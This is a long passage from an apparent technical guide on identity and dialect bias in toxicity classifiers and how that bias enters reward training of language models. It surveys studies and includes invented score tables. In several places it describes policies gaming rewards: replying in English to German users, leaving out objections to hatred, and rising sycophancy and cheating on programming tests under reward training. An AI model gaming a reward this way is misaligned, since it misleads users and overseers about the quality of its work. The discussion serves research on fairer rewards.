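- The BNSP AUC compares toxic texts that mention the group with harmless texts from the background. A low value means that abuse of the group often scores lower than harmless text.

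The following comments and scores are invented.

| Comment | Mentions gay people | Toxic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| My brother is gay. | yes | no | 0.30 |
| I am a gay man. | yes | no | 0.65 |
| Gay people disgust me. | yes | yes | 0.92 |
| My brother is a plumber. | no | no | 0.10 |
| Nobody wants your stupid opinion. | no | yes | 0.55 |
| You are an idiot. | no | yes | 0.80 |

Both harmless comments about gay people score below the toxic one, so the subgroup AUC is 1. For the BPSN AUC, the harmless comments' scores of 0.30 and 0.65 are each compared with the toxic background scores of 0.55 and 0.80. The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four pairs, but "I am a gay man" outscores "Nobody wants your stupid opinion", so the result is 0.75. The BNSP AUC is 1 because its only pair has the harmless background comment at 0.10 and the toxic comment about gay people at 0.92.

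No single threshold sorts all six comments correctly, because any threshold low enough to catch the insult that scored 0.55 also flags the statement that scored 0.65. A tester who looked only at the comments about gay people would miss this and conclude that the classifier works perfectly.

A bias can remain even when all three AUCs equal 1, because harmless texts about a group can score higher than other harmless texts but lower than toxic ones. Borkan and colleagues' average equality gap detects this. For harmless texts, it is the probability that one about the group outscores one from the background, minus one half. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means no bias. In the invented table it is 0.5.

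Borkan and colleagues, also at Jigsaw, applied these measures to the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier. Jigsaw had trained the sixth with the rebalancing method. The table gives results for the template sentences.

| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, sixth version | Gap for harmless texts, first version | Gap for harmless texts, sixth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
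| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" outscored an abusive sentence about another group more often than not. The sixth version usually scored the abusive sentence higher, a large improvement for a moderator who sorts comments by score. For reward training, the last two columns matter more. A gap of 0.47 means that a harmless sentence with "gay" still outscored a harmless sentence about another group in about 97% of comparisons. If the reward were one minus the score, a policy would lose some reward nearly every time it used the word. The gap depends only on the order of the scores, so a tester also needs the mean difference to see how much reward is lost.

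Template sentences are short and simple, so Borkan and colleagues also collected 1.8 million real comments and had crowd-workers label 450,000 of them by the groups they mentioned. About 28% of the comments that mentioned gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The sixth version was less biased than the first on comments of under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of the harmless text, but the two versions differed much less across comments of all lengths. The measures did not improve for some groups, including Black and Asian people, for which Jigsaw had added no harmless text. A language model's answers usually run well past 100 characters, so a team should test the classifier on texts of the length its policy will write.

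Jigsaw documented this failure in its own product, released the 1.8 million comments, and in 2019 ran a public competition to reduce the bias. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues call such openness rare among commercial providers. They add that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much, and that the amount of criticism doesn't show that its closed competitors were better.

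### Functional tests

Harmless sentences can also mention hatred in order to reject it. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate and asked what moderation systems get wrong. They used the answers and earlier research to build 29 functional tests, each containing one kind of sentence, with 3,728 sentences in all. Five annotators labelled each sentence, and the researchers kept only those that at least four annotators gave the intended label.

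They tested Perspective in December 2020. They used its "identity attack" score, which is closer to hate speech, instead of its toxicity score, and counted anything above 50% as hateful. The table shows how often Perspective correctly left harmless sentences unflagged.

| Kind of harmless sentence | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two [group]." | 84.1% |
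| Praise for a group | "[group] are great." | 54.0% |
| Slur that its targets have reclaimed | a speaker's proud use of a slur for their own group | 28.4% |
| Objection that names the hateful claim | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | 18.4% |
| Objection that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 15.6% |
| Hateful phrase with a negation | "No [group] deserves to die." | 3.8% |

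Perspective labelled 89.5% of the hateful sentences correctly, so its errors were mostly on harmless sentences. It also correctly labelled 98% of the harmless sentences with swear words, which suggests that it had learned to distinguish some uses of swear words but rarely recognised when a sentence was rejecting hatred. A chatbot that answers a question about racism often has to name the view it rejects. If the reward were one minus this score, a policy would earn more by leaving the objection out.

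Accuracy was similar for the seven groups in the test, ranging from 79.6% to 80.8%. This is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because about three-quarters of the sentences used to calculate these figures were hateful. A classifier can identify hateful sentences well for every group and still wrongly flag harmless sentences about one group more often than those about another.

Reclaimed slurs are one kind of playful rudeness that classifiers can mistake for toxicity. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) draw on linguistic research into "mock impoliteness", the exchange of friendly insults that helps LGBTQ people cope with hostility. They argue that scoring toxicity without accounting for this purpose puts LGBTQ voices at risk. *Lost in Moderation*, by Hartmann and colleagues, summarizes the study as finding that Perspective systematically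 over-flagged speech from LGBTQ communities.

Drag queens' mock insults contain rude words, unlike "I am a gay man", so an annotator who doesn't know the speakers could reasonably label them toxic. Adding harmless encyclopedia text to the training data would do little to correct this error, because the classifier receives no information about who is talking to whom.

### Missed hate and false alarms

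*Lost in Moderation* compares five commercial moderation services on several sets of labelled texts. Results on two of the sets show that the balance between wrong flags and misses depends on the kind of text. ToxiGen is mostly machine-written statements with implied hatred, while HateXplain is short posts by people, many with explicit language. The table gives the share of harmless texts that each service wrongly flagged and the share of hateful texts that it missed.

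| Service | ToxiGen, wrongly flagged | ToxiGen, missed | HateXplain, wrongly flagged | HateXplain, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

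One figure looks doubtful. OpenAI's reported accuracy on ToxiGen, 70.3%, would imply that it missed about 54% of the hateful statements, not 33.2%.

Perspective flagged almost nothing harmless in ToxiGen and missed three-quarters of the hate, but on HateXplain it wrongly flagged four harmless posts in ten. Testing it on only one of these sets would mislead a team about its errors. The high miss rate on ToxiGen also depends on the threshold. Perspective's AUC there was 0.83, so hateful statements usually scored higher than harmless ones, but most still fell below the threshold. A policy would lose no reward for most of these hateful statements if the reward depended only on the threshold, and would usually lose a little if the reward was one minus the score.

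Hartmann and colleagues also ran a paired test, replacing a term for a minority with a term for the corresponding majority. In harmless sentences, most minority terms raised the score, and terms for LGBTQ people did so in every service. Terms for gay people raised it by 0.24 on average. OpenAI's service had the smallest gaps. Terms for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than "white", so a tester cannot assume that every minority term is penalised. The gaps were smaller in hateful sentences, where scores are already near 1 and cannot rise much, so harmless sentences give a more sensitive test.

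The researchers used a method called SHAP to find out which words caused the errors. They masked words in the misclassified sentences in many combinations and calculated each word's average effect on the score. Words such as "gay", "black" and "Muslim" contributed heavily to false alarms, while positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" made the classifier more likely to miss hateful sentences.

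Both kinds of error can occur when a classifier mostly adds up points for individual words. Such a classifier wrongly flags "I am a gay man" because "gay" adds points and nothing offsets them. It misses "People like that are lucky we let them live here" because the sentence contains no identity term, slur or swear word, and "lucky" may even lower its score. In both cases, the classifier relies on words that are only correlated with abuse. ToxiGen has an example of abuse that links a person's worth to the melanin in their skin without naming any group.

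Two of the researchers then read and classified a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Neutral sentences with an identity term made up only 6% of Perspective's false alarms, compared with 27% for Microsoft's service. This fits with Jigsaw's long effort to remove that error from Perspective. Harmless uses of slurs made up 23% of Perspective's false alarms. The readers judged another 13% to be hateful, so some of the errors in the table come from mistakes in the datasets' labels.

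### Words and texts in other languages

The lists of identity terms in these tests reflect mostly American concerns. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, looked for words that Perspective misjudges in other countries. "You are a Tamilian!" (a person from the Tamil people of southern India) scored 0.74 for toxicity, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. An English sentence that began with a common Hindi obscenity in Latin letters scored 0.10, but it scored 0.97 when the obscenity was in English. A policy rewarded for low toxicity scores could therefore earn nearly the full reward for text that contains Hindi obscenities.

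Ghosh and colleagues chose those examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common such errors are. Their method is useful to a tester who doesn't know the local vocabulary. They collected 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico, and extracted the words that were unusually frequent in each country's high-scoring tweets. They put these words into 33 template sentences, recorded how much each word changed the score, and asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were.

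Words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised the classifier's score, but raters in India found them no more offensive than words that did not change it. The raters found some words offensive that raised the score only slightly, including a slur for journalists. Nigerian raters found the words that the researchers had thought harmless to be more offensive than expected. A team that relied on its own intuition about another country would have miscounted the classifier's errors there.

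A classifier can also score text in one language higher than text in another. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, scored about 2.7 million tweets from European countries with Perspective. The median score was 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 in the others. To check whether people in German-speaking countries simply write ruder tweets, the researchers machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English, and the median fell from 0.132 to 0.012.

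Italian tweets kept almost the same scores when translated into English, which suggests that the drop in scores did not come from translation software softening insults. When the researchers translated Italian tweets into German, the German versions scored higher. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, although encyclopedia text is unlikely to be toxic in either language. Together these checks make a fault in the classifier much more likely than a difference in how politely people write.

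At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation. Nogara and colleagues could not find the cause. Umlauts made little difference, and no particular words explained the pattern. A few exact scores made up more than a tenth of all the German results, which suggests a technical fault.

In reward training, a constant penalty on German cancels out when German answers to the same prompt are compared, as a penalty on the prompt's dialect does. If some of the answers are in English, the penalty doesn't apply to them, so a policy could gain reward by replying to German users in English. The clusters of identical scores suggest that the German penalty probably isn't constant, so it would also add errors to comparisons between German answers.

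Tests written for English cannot simply be translated. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends *HateCheck* to ten other languages. It omits reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents, and it adapts the misspelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin script. A team needs separate results for each language its policy will write in.

### Identity terms in published reward models

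Reward models learn from people's choices between responses, without toxicity labels, but they may still give lower scores to identity terms. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten published reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question about "the greatest thing ever" that Yang later used for dialect words. Each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

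For one small model, the top answers included "love" and "wonder", while "blacks" was among the lowest, alongside "killers", "massacres" and "Hitler". Across their analyses, Christian and colleagues report that models systematically devalued references to groups, including "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews". The models also differed widely from one another, even when they came from the same developer, so testing one model doesn't replace testing another.

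The researchers suggest that training for harmlessness may be the cause, but their study did not establish this. The mechanism could resemble the one in the Wikipedia data. If the responses people reject as harmful mention certain groups more often than the responses they prefer, a reward model can learn to penalize the groups' names as well as the attacks.

Scores for one-word answers are weak evidence of how a reward model scores ordinary ones. Any group of people is an odd answer to that question, many readers find "blacks" disrespectful as a noun, and the same model's lowest-scoring tokens also included "pathologist". A team choosing a reward model could test it better with whole answers that differ only in the group they mention, such as two recommendations of a novel, one about a gay couple and the other about a straight couple. If mentioning the gay couple lowers the score across many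 such pairs, the reward model has a bias that could affect a policy trained with it.

### What to record

A service can change after the test, so a tester should save every text with its raw score. Averages alone are not enough to recalculate the results with another threshold or compare the same texts later. Hartmann and colleagues advise recording the date of the query, the threshold and, where the provider discloses it, the version of the service. The tester should also record the language setting and which score they used, since Perspective's toxicity and identity-attack scores can disagree.

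The tester should record results in a separate row for each term and each language. An invented entry might read: "Toxicity score, English, 3 March 2026, 'gay' against 'straight', 200 harmless pairs of 300 to 500 characters, mean gap +0.11, wrongly flagged at 0.5: 14% against 3%." A second entry would give the share of hateful texts about the same group that the classifier missed. The tester should also note who decided which texts were harmful, and whether those people belong to the groups or speak the language.

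The record should list the terms and kinds of sentence the test left out. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on a functional test shows only that the classifier lacks one particular weakness. A classifier that passes every test sentence containing "gay" may still wrongly flag sentences containing "Tamilian".

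## Choosing, correcting or combining classifiers

A classifier that fails some of these tests may still be usable. False alarms on German text, for example, do no harm if the policy will only write English. If the classifier makes errors on text that the policy will write, a team can replace it, correct it or combine it with others. Teams that rely on Perspective have to replace it because it is shutting down.

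Replacing the classifier usually takes the least work, but it helps only if the new one makes different mistakes. A team can check this by running the saved test texts through both classifiers.

### What is available

The table compares the main options as of December 2026. Llama Guard comes from Meta and ShieldGemma from Google.

| Classifier | What it measures | Training data | Languages | Can a team keep one version? | May its output train another model? |
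|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Toxicity, under Jigsaw's labelling scheme | Comments from Wikipedia and the Civil Comments platform | English; one version covers seven languages | Yes, by saving a copy | Yes, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Thirteen categories of harm | Public, partner and user data, plus synthetic text | More accurate than its predecessor across forty | A dated model name exists, but OpenAI runs the model | Not for models that compete with OpenAI's, with some exceptions |
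| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | Breaches of a written policy | Texts labelled safe or unsafe | Depends on the release | Yes, by saving a copy | Depends on the release's licence |
| Qwen3Guard | Whether a prompt or response is safe | Texts labelled safe or unsafe | Depends on the release | Yes, by saving a copy | Depends on the release's licence |
| Published reward models | Which response people would prefer | People's choices between responses | Depends on the model | Yes, by saving a copy | Depends on the model's licence |
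| General model as judge | Whatever the question asks | General text and the developer's further training | Depends on the model | Only if the team can download it | Depends on the provider's terms |

A team using a guard model or reward model has to read the model card and licence of the exact release it downloads. A licence that lets anyone run the model may still set conditions on training another model with its output.

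Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Laura Hanu built it at the company Unitary, using comments that Jigsaw released for three public competitions between 2018 and 2020. Perspective and Detoxify therefore learned from labels produced under similar instructions, and a team that switches from one to the other may keep the same blind spots. Hanu warns in *unbiased-toxic-roberta* that Detoxify will probably class a comment with swear words as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". One of its three versions is toxic-bert, which Ghimire used to compare AAE and mainstream texts.

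Another version, "unbiased", was trained on data from the 2019 competition, which also has labels for the groups that a comment mentions. Training used nine of these labels, including "black", "muslim" and "homosexual, gay or lesbian" but not "transgender" or "asian". The model scored 0.936 on the competition's measure of accuracy and bias, close to the winner's 0.947. That measure combines AUCs, so a high score doesn't rule out a consistent penalty on harmless mentions of a group. The measure also doesn't test how the model treats dialect.

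Hanu also warns that the copies of Detoxify on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, give different results from the ones in Detoxify's own library, so a team should test the copy it will train with. Unitary's *Detoxify* page lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which has no clause against training other models.

OpenAI's endpoint scores text by category rather than for toxicity as such. Its *Moderation* guide lists categories that include harassment, hate, self-harm, violence and advice on committing crimes. Harassment requires a target, so "life's a bitch" should pass. Accuracy varies a good deal between categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.95 for sexual content, 0.79 for hate and 0.64 for threatening harassment, where 1 means that the classifier ranks every harmful text above every harmless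 one. A reward that adds up the category scores would be much more reliable about some harms than about others.

The same document describes how OpenAI tried to reduce bias by filling in templates such as "[subject] is selfish". Inserting a group of people made a hateful example, and inserting an object such as "black blanket" made a safe one. Adding 69,000 such examples raised an earlier version's accuracy on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, but this figure doesn't measure bias. The examples could teach the classifier that "black" is harmless before "blanket", but the groups appear only in hateful sentences in these templates. Dixon's rebalancing instead added harmless text about the groups. *Lost in Moderation* still found some identity bias in OpenAI's service.

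OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* says the scores were calibrated to reflect the likelihood that a text belongs to a category. This makes one minus the score easier to interpret than it was with Perspective, at least for texts like those OpenAI calibrated on. But the guide warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content. A policy rewarded for low scores could then lose reward for explaining why it won't help.

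OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, but its terms may not allow a company to train a chatbot on its scores. OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to use output to develop models that compete with its products, unless a "Permitted Exception" applies. One version of OpenAI's *Business terms* makes an exception for classifiers that the customer keeps to itself, which would not cover a chatbot. A company that plans to train a chatbot on these scores should ask OpenAI in writing whether a moderation score counts as output and whether the chatbot competes with OpenAI's products. The same questions arise when one of OpenAI's general models is used as the judge.

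Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier comes with both results tied to a fixed version and a statement of where its definition stops applying. For new projects, they recommend models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers over closed services. This advice is sensible for reward training too, because a team can inspect a saved copy of the model, retrain it and run it as often as it likes.

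### Comparing candidates without training

Test sets show which errors a classifier makes, but not which classifier would produce the better policy. Training a policy with each candidate would answer that, but it would take a lot of compute. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a comparison that takes less compute and uses only outputs from the reference model.

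A simple way to compare candidate classifiers before training is to have the reference model write several answers to each prompt, say 16, and have each classifier pick the one it scores highest. People then rate the chosen answers without knowing which classifier chose them. If the share of answers in African American English (AAE), or of answers that mention gay characters, is smaller among a classifier's picks than among all the answers, the team has found a blind spot. The raters need to know the dialects and groups concerned, or they may repeat the classifier's mistakes.

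Picking the best of N answers is a reasonable stand-in for a trained policy. In experiments on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that it came close to the highest reward any method could reach for a given KL divergence. The common training algorithms they tested fell well short of that limit, so a real training run might show less of the effect at the same divergence. The comparison also covers only text that the reference model already writes, so it can't show how a classifier would score the strange outputs a policy may discover after thousands of rounds of training.

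### Correcting a classifier's dialect bias

A team that has the classifier's training data can try to remove the bias and retrain the classifier. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether automatic methods could do this, using 86,000 tweets from the larger of the two labelled datasets in which Sap and colleagues had earlier found dialect bias. The models are now old, but the comparison of methods is still instructive.

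One method trains two models together. The first receives as input only the feature that causes the bias, such as the estimated probability that a tweet is in African American English. Because this model accounts for whatever dialect alone can predict, the second has to learn from the rest of the tweet. After training, researchers keep only the second model.

Another method removes training examples that are too easy, on the theory that a classifier gets these right through superficial cues such as a swear word. Zhou and colleagues kept a third of the training tweets, and in one version they chose those that were hardest for a trial classifier.

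They also tried changing the labels. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, translated the AAE tweets into mainstream English. If annotators had labelled a tweet toxic but a classifier classed its translation as harmless, the researchers changed the label to harmless. They changed 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic.

The first column of results in the table uses the dataset's own labels. The other two come from a separate collection of tweets by people who had reported their race.

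| Training data or method | Harmless AAE tweets wrongly flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | African American authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Two models trained together | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

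Keeping only the hardest tweets in the training data reduced false alarms on African American English, but the gap between how often African American and white authors' tweets were flagged barely changed, from 5.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Correcting the labels narrowed it to 3.7 points. This was the best result in the study, but it left about two-thirds of the disparity, assuming the two groups' tweets were equally toxic.

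Fixing one blind spot can make another worse. When Zhou and colleagues used the two-model method to reduce bias against swear words, false alarms on harmless tweets containing them fell from 64.7% to 43.7%. But false alarms on harmless tweets with identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim" rose from 10.2% to 14.0%, and overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. Some of that drop in accuracy may come from correct answers being marked wrong, because the test labels contain the same bias as the training labels. After any correction, a team should rerun all its earlier tests, including those the classifier passed.

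Zhou and colleagues intended the relabelling as a demonstration and advise against using it in a real system. They checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84%. A translation can remove an insult along with the dialect, and GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE. They recommend having AAE speakers label the tweets instead. A team could relabel Detoxify's training data this way, since Jigsaw's comments are public, but it couldn't do so for a hosted service whose training data it can't see.

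### Training a less biased reward

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, built a corrected classifier and used it in reinforcement learning. Their system, Reinforce-Detoxify, is one of the few attempts to trace identity bias from a classifier to the policy trained with it.

Their reward model learned six tasks at once from the 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw released in 2019. The main task was to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, and the others were to identify the type of toxicity and any gender, religion, race or sexual orientation that a comment mentioned. All six tasks shared one underlying network, BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. The hope is that a network trained to identify mentions of Muslims as a separate task will rely on those mentions less when judging toxicity. The training doesn't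 ensure this, because it doesn't penalise the network for using a religion as a sign of toxicity.

The policy was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which continued sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Its reward for each output was

toxicity-task score − β × log(policy probability ÷ reference probability)

where the score is positive for harmless text and negative for toxic text. β started at 0.1. The training program raised it when the policy had moved further from the reference model than a target of 18 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) and lowered it when the policy was closer than that. The penalty was necessary. In a run without it, the policy produced harmless nonsense, such as one word fragment repeated to the end of the output.

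Faal and colleagues tested the models on 4,000 held-out RealToxicityPrompts openings, half of them toxic, and on openings from BOLD, a set of Wikipedia sentences about people of different genders, races and religions. Each model generated 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens per opening, and Perspective scored them. The table shows how often at least one of the 20 scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity.

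| Sentence openings | GPT-2 before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| Harmless | 23.4% | 0.5% |
| About African Americans | 44.7% | 1.8% |
| About European Americans | 37.4% | 1.8% |
| About Asian Americans | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| About religions | 45.3% | 2.0% |

The method clearly lowered Perspective's scores, and the gap between openings about African Americans and European Americans disappeared. It also beat three earlier detoxification methods. But the results don't show that the extra identity tasks were responsible, because Faal and colleagues never trained a policy with an ordinary toxicity classifier as the reward. They compared the six-task classifier with the ordinary one only on Jigsaw's comments, where it had a higher F1 score (0.89 against 0.77), which accounts for both misses and false alarms. They did not report false alarms for each group, so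 we don't know how much identity bias remained in their reward.

Another weakness is that the reward model was trained on Jigsaw's labels and the results were scored with Jigsaw's own classifier, so an error common to both would look like success. A policy could also score low on toxicity by changing the subject whenever an opening mentions a group. On openings about religions, perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose from 71 to 95, which may reflect a problem of this kind. For the other groups it stayed close to GPT-2's level. To settle the matter, someone would have to train one policy with each classifier, then measure how often and how naturally each policy writes about the groups.

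### Combining several classifiers

If no single classifier is good enough, a team can score each output with several. Taking the mean reduces the effect of any one classifier's mistake, and taking the median removes it if the others agree. A more cautious rule is to use the worst score (the highest toxicity or the lowest reward), so that an output has to score well with every classifier.

Suppose three classifiers, A, B and C, score three texts. The scores are invented, and a perfect classifier would give 0.10 to harmless texts and 0.90 to hateful ones. Columns A, B and C show each classifier making a different mistake. The last column shows what happens if all three make the same mistakes.

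| Text | A | B | C | Mean | Median | Worst | Any rule, if errors are shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They be late. (harmless) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| My brother is gay. (harmless) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| People like that are lucky we let them live here. (hateful) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If the reward is one minus the score, using classifier A alone makes the reward for the AAE sentence 0.60 too low. Using the mean reduces that error to 0.20, but it also makes the reward 0.20 too low for the sentence about a gay brother, which A had scored correctly. The median gets all three texts right. Using the worst score catches the hateful remark but applies the full error to both harmless sentences. When every classifier gives the same wrong score, the choice of rule makes no difference.

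Suppose three classifiers each wrongly flag 10% of harmless texts. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will wrongly flag only 2.8% of those texts, while using the worst score to be safe will flag 27.1%, nearly triple the rate of a single classifier. If the three always err on the same texts, either rule will wrongly flag 10%.

Scores need a common scale before a team combines them. One classifier may give ordinary text 0.05 and another 0.0001, so their mean depends almost entirely on the first. Replacing each score with its rank among the same classifier's scores on a fixed set of texts avoids this. Reward models trained on comparisons between answers also have an arbitrary offset for each prompt, because adding the same number to every answer's score leaves the comparisons unchanged. Subtracting each model's average score for several answers to the same prompt removes the offset.

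The main study of combined reward models is *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023). They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then trained each of the five into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The tasks were helpful conversation, summaries of Reddit posts and factually accurate news summaries.

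The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about outputs from a policy trained on one of them. Models built from different starting models disagreed most, so combining five of these was more useful than combining models that shared a starting model. When each single model or group picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, a larger reward model rated the pick above the reference model's own summary in 85.3% of cases for single models, 87.3% for groups from one starting model and 90% for groups from five. Averaging a group's scores usually worked as well as any other way of combining them, while using the lowest score worked less well overall.

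In reinforcement learning, the groups also reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. Eisenstein and colleagues found habits that every model in a group rewarded. With the helpfulness reward, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly half, although people had preferred lists no more often than they had rejected them. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which left less room for error. Comparing the five models' scores did not reveal these problems because the models agreed with each other.

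Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved a result that explains this pattern. As a team adds reward models drawn from the same source, the policy trained on their mean score approaches the policy that training on the source's average score would produce. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models, so quadrupling n halves it. If the source's average score is right, the policy approaches the ideal one, but if that average is biased, adding models makes the policy converge on the bias more reliably.

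*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found the same partial benefit when it tested averaged reward models as a baseline. In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reward training raised the rate of sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) from 34.1% to 67.6%, while training with averaged reward models raised it to 49.8%. The rate of cheating on programming tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9% with one reward model and to 40.6% with several. Averaging thus prevented about half of the increase in sycophancy and less than a third of the increase in cheating. It also lowered the helpfulness score from 79.2 to 66.9.

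Neither set of experiments concerned toxicity or dialect, and both used reward models that the researchers trained themselves. Third-party classifiers share some blind spots, even though they come from different companies and might be expected to differ more. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the score in all five services that *Lost in Moderation* tested, and all 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested scored mainstream answers above AAE ones. Combining any of them would leave those biases in place. But NSFW-T flagged more harmless prompts in AAE, while OpenAI's service flagged hardly any in either dialect, so those two might correct each other.

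The paired tests provide the data to check this. Suppose one classifier wrongly flags 14% of the harmless AAE texts and another flags 10%. If their errors were independent, about 1.4% of the texts would be flagged by both. If the two classifiers instead flag the same 9% of texts, they share most of their errors, and adding the second increases the cost with little benefit.

### Guard models that follow a written policy

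Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can take a developer's written definition of harm as part of their input and judge whether a text violates it. The developer can therefore use this policy to correct a blind spot without retraining the model. If a guard model flags "His ass was tired", the developer can add a sentence saying that this use of "ass" is harmless in African American English.

Sap and colleagues' annotators rated AAE tweets as less offensive after similar instructions, which is some reason to expect this to work. But a guard model may ignore an instruction or apply it too broadly, and only another round of paired tests can show how it responds.

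Hartmann and colleagues see such models as an improvement in one respect, since a classifier with a fixed definition can't adapt to its setting. But they object that whoever writes the prompt now chooses the definition, and that developers track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. Small differences in wording can matter a great deal, as with Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and its labelling instructions, where one used "and" and the other "or".

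Suppose a guard model could be given either of two invented policies. One reads, "Flag rude or disrespectful language." The other reads, "Flag language that demeans a person or group. Do not flag swear words used for emphasis, or the word 'ass' in African American English." The first is likely to cause false alarms on African American English. Under the second, the guard model should pass "His ass was tired", but it is unclear whether it should flag "Get your dumb ass out of here", which demeans someone with a word the policy exempts. If the guard model passes such sentences, the model being trained could insult people without losing reward, as long as it used the exempted word.

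Writing a policy is much like writing instructions for annotators, and a policy's author needs the same help from people who speak the dialect or belong to the groups. The author should also set aside some test pairs until the wording is final, because rewording a policy until every test sentence passes may produce a text that works for those sentences and few others.

Even a perfect policy doesn't remove what the guard model learned in training. If its training texts linked African American English (AAE) with harm, the model may still be more likely to flag a breach in AAE than in mainstream English. Running three differently worded policies through one guard model therefore doesn't give three independent judgments, because the model's errors are common to all three. A general-purpose model used as a judge has the same weakness, and Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers who use one to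 publish its settings and full instructions.

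## Turning the score into a reward and calculating the effect of a bias

After choosing a classifier, a team has to convert its score into a reward. Depending on the conversion, the same biased score can nearly remove a dialect from the policy's writing or barely affect it. For training with a KL penalty, the team can predict the effect with a short formula that uses the score gaps measured in a paired test.

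### Recipes in use

Both *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* used one minus the Perspective score of the finished output as the reward. They trained GPT-2 Large with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

To show the policy which sentence caused a bad score, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback* also tested a reward after every sentence, equal to the change in the score:

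reward for a sentence = score of the text before it − score of the text including it

Suppose the score starts at 0.02 and is 0.05 after one sentence, 0.45 after two and 0.30 after three. (These scores are invented.) The three rewards are −0.03, −0.40 and +0.15. When they are added together, the intermediate scores cancel:

(0.02 − 0.05) + (0.05 − 0.45) + (0.45 − 0.30) = 0.02 − 0.30 = −0.28

The total is always the start score minus the end score. The start score is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the total differs from one minus the end score only by a constant, and any bias in the end score carries over in full. But the penalty now falls on the sentence that raised the score, so a policy may learn faster to avoid a particular phrase that raises the classifier's score, with less harm to the surrounding sentences.

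The sentence rewards worked better by Perspective's own measure. The most toxic of four outputs per prompt scored 0.192 on average before training, 0.130 after training with whole-text rewards and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. The researchers found that raising β made the text more fluent but more toxic. They chose a β of 0.3 for the whole-text reward and 0.1 for the sentence reward, so the weaker penalty may explain part of the sentence reward's advantage.

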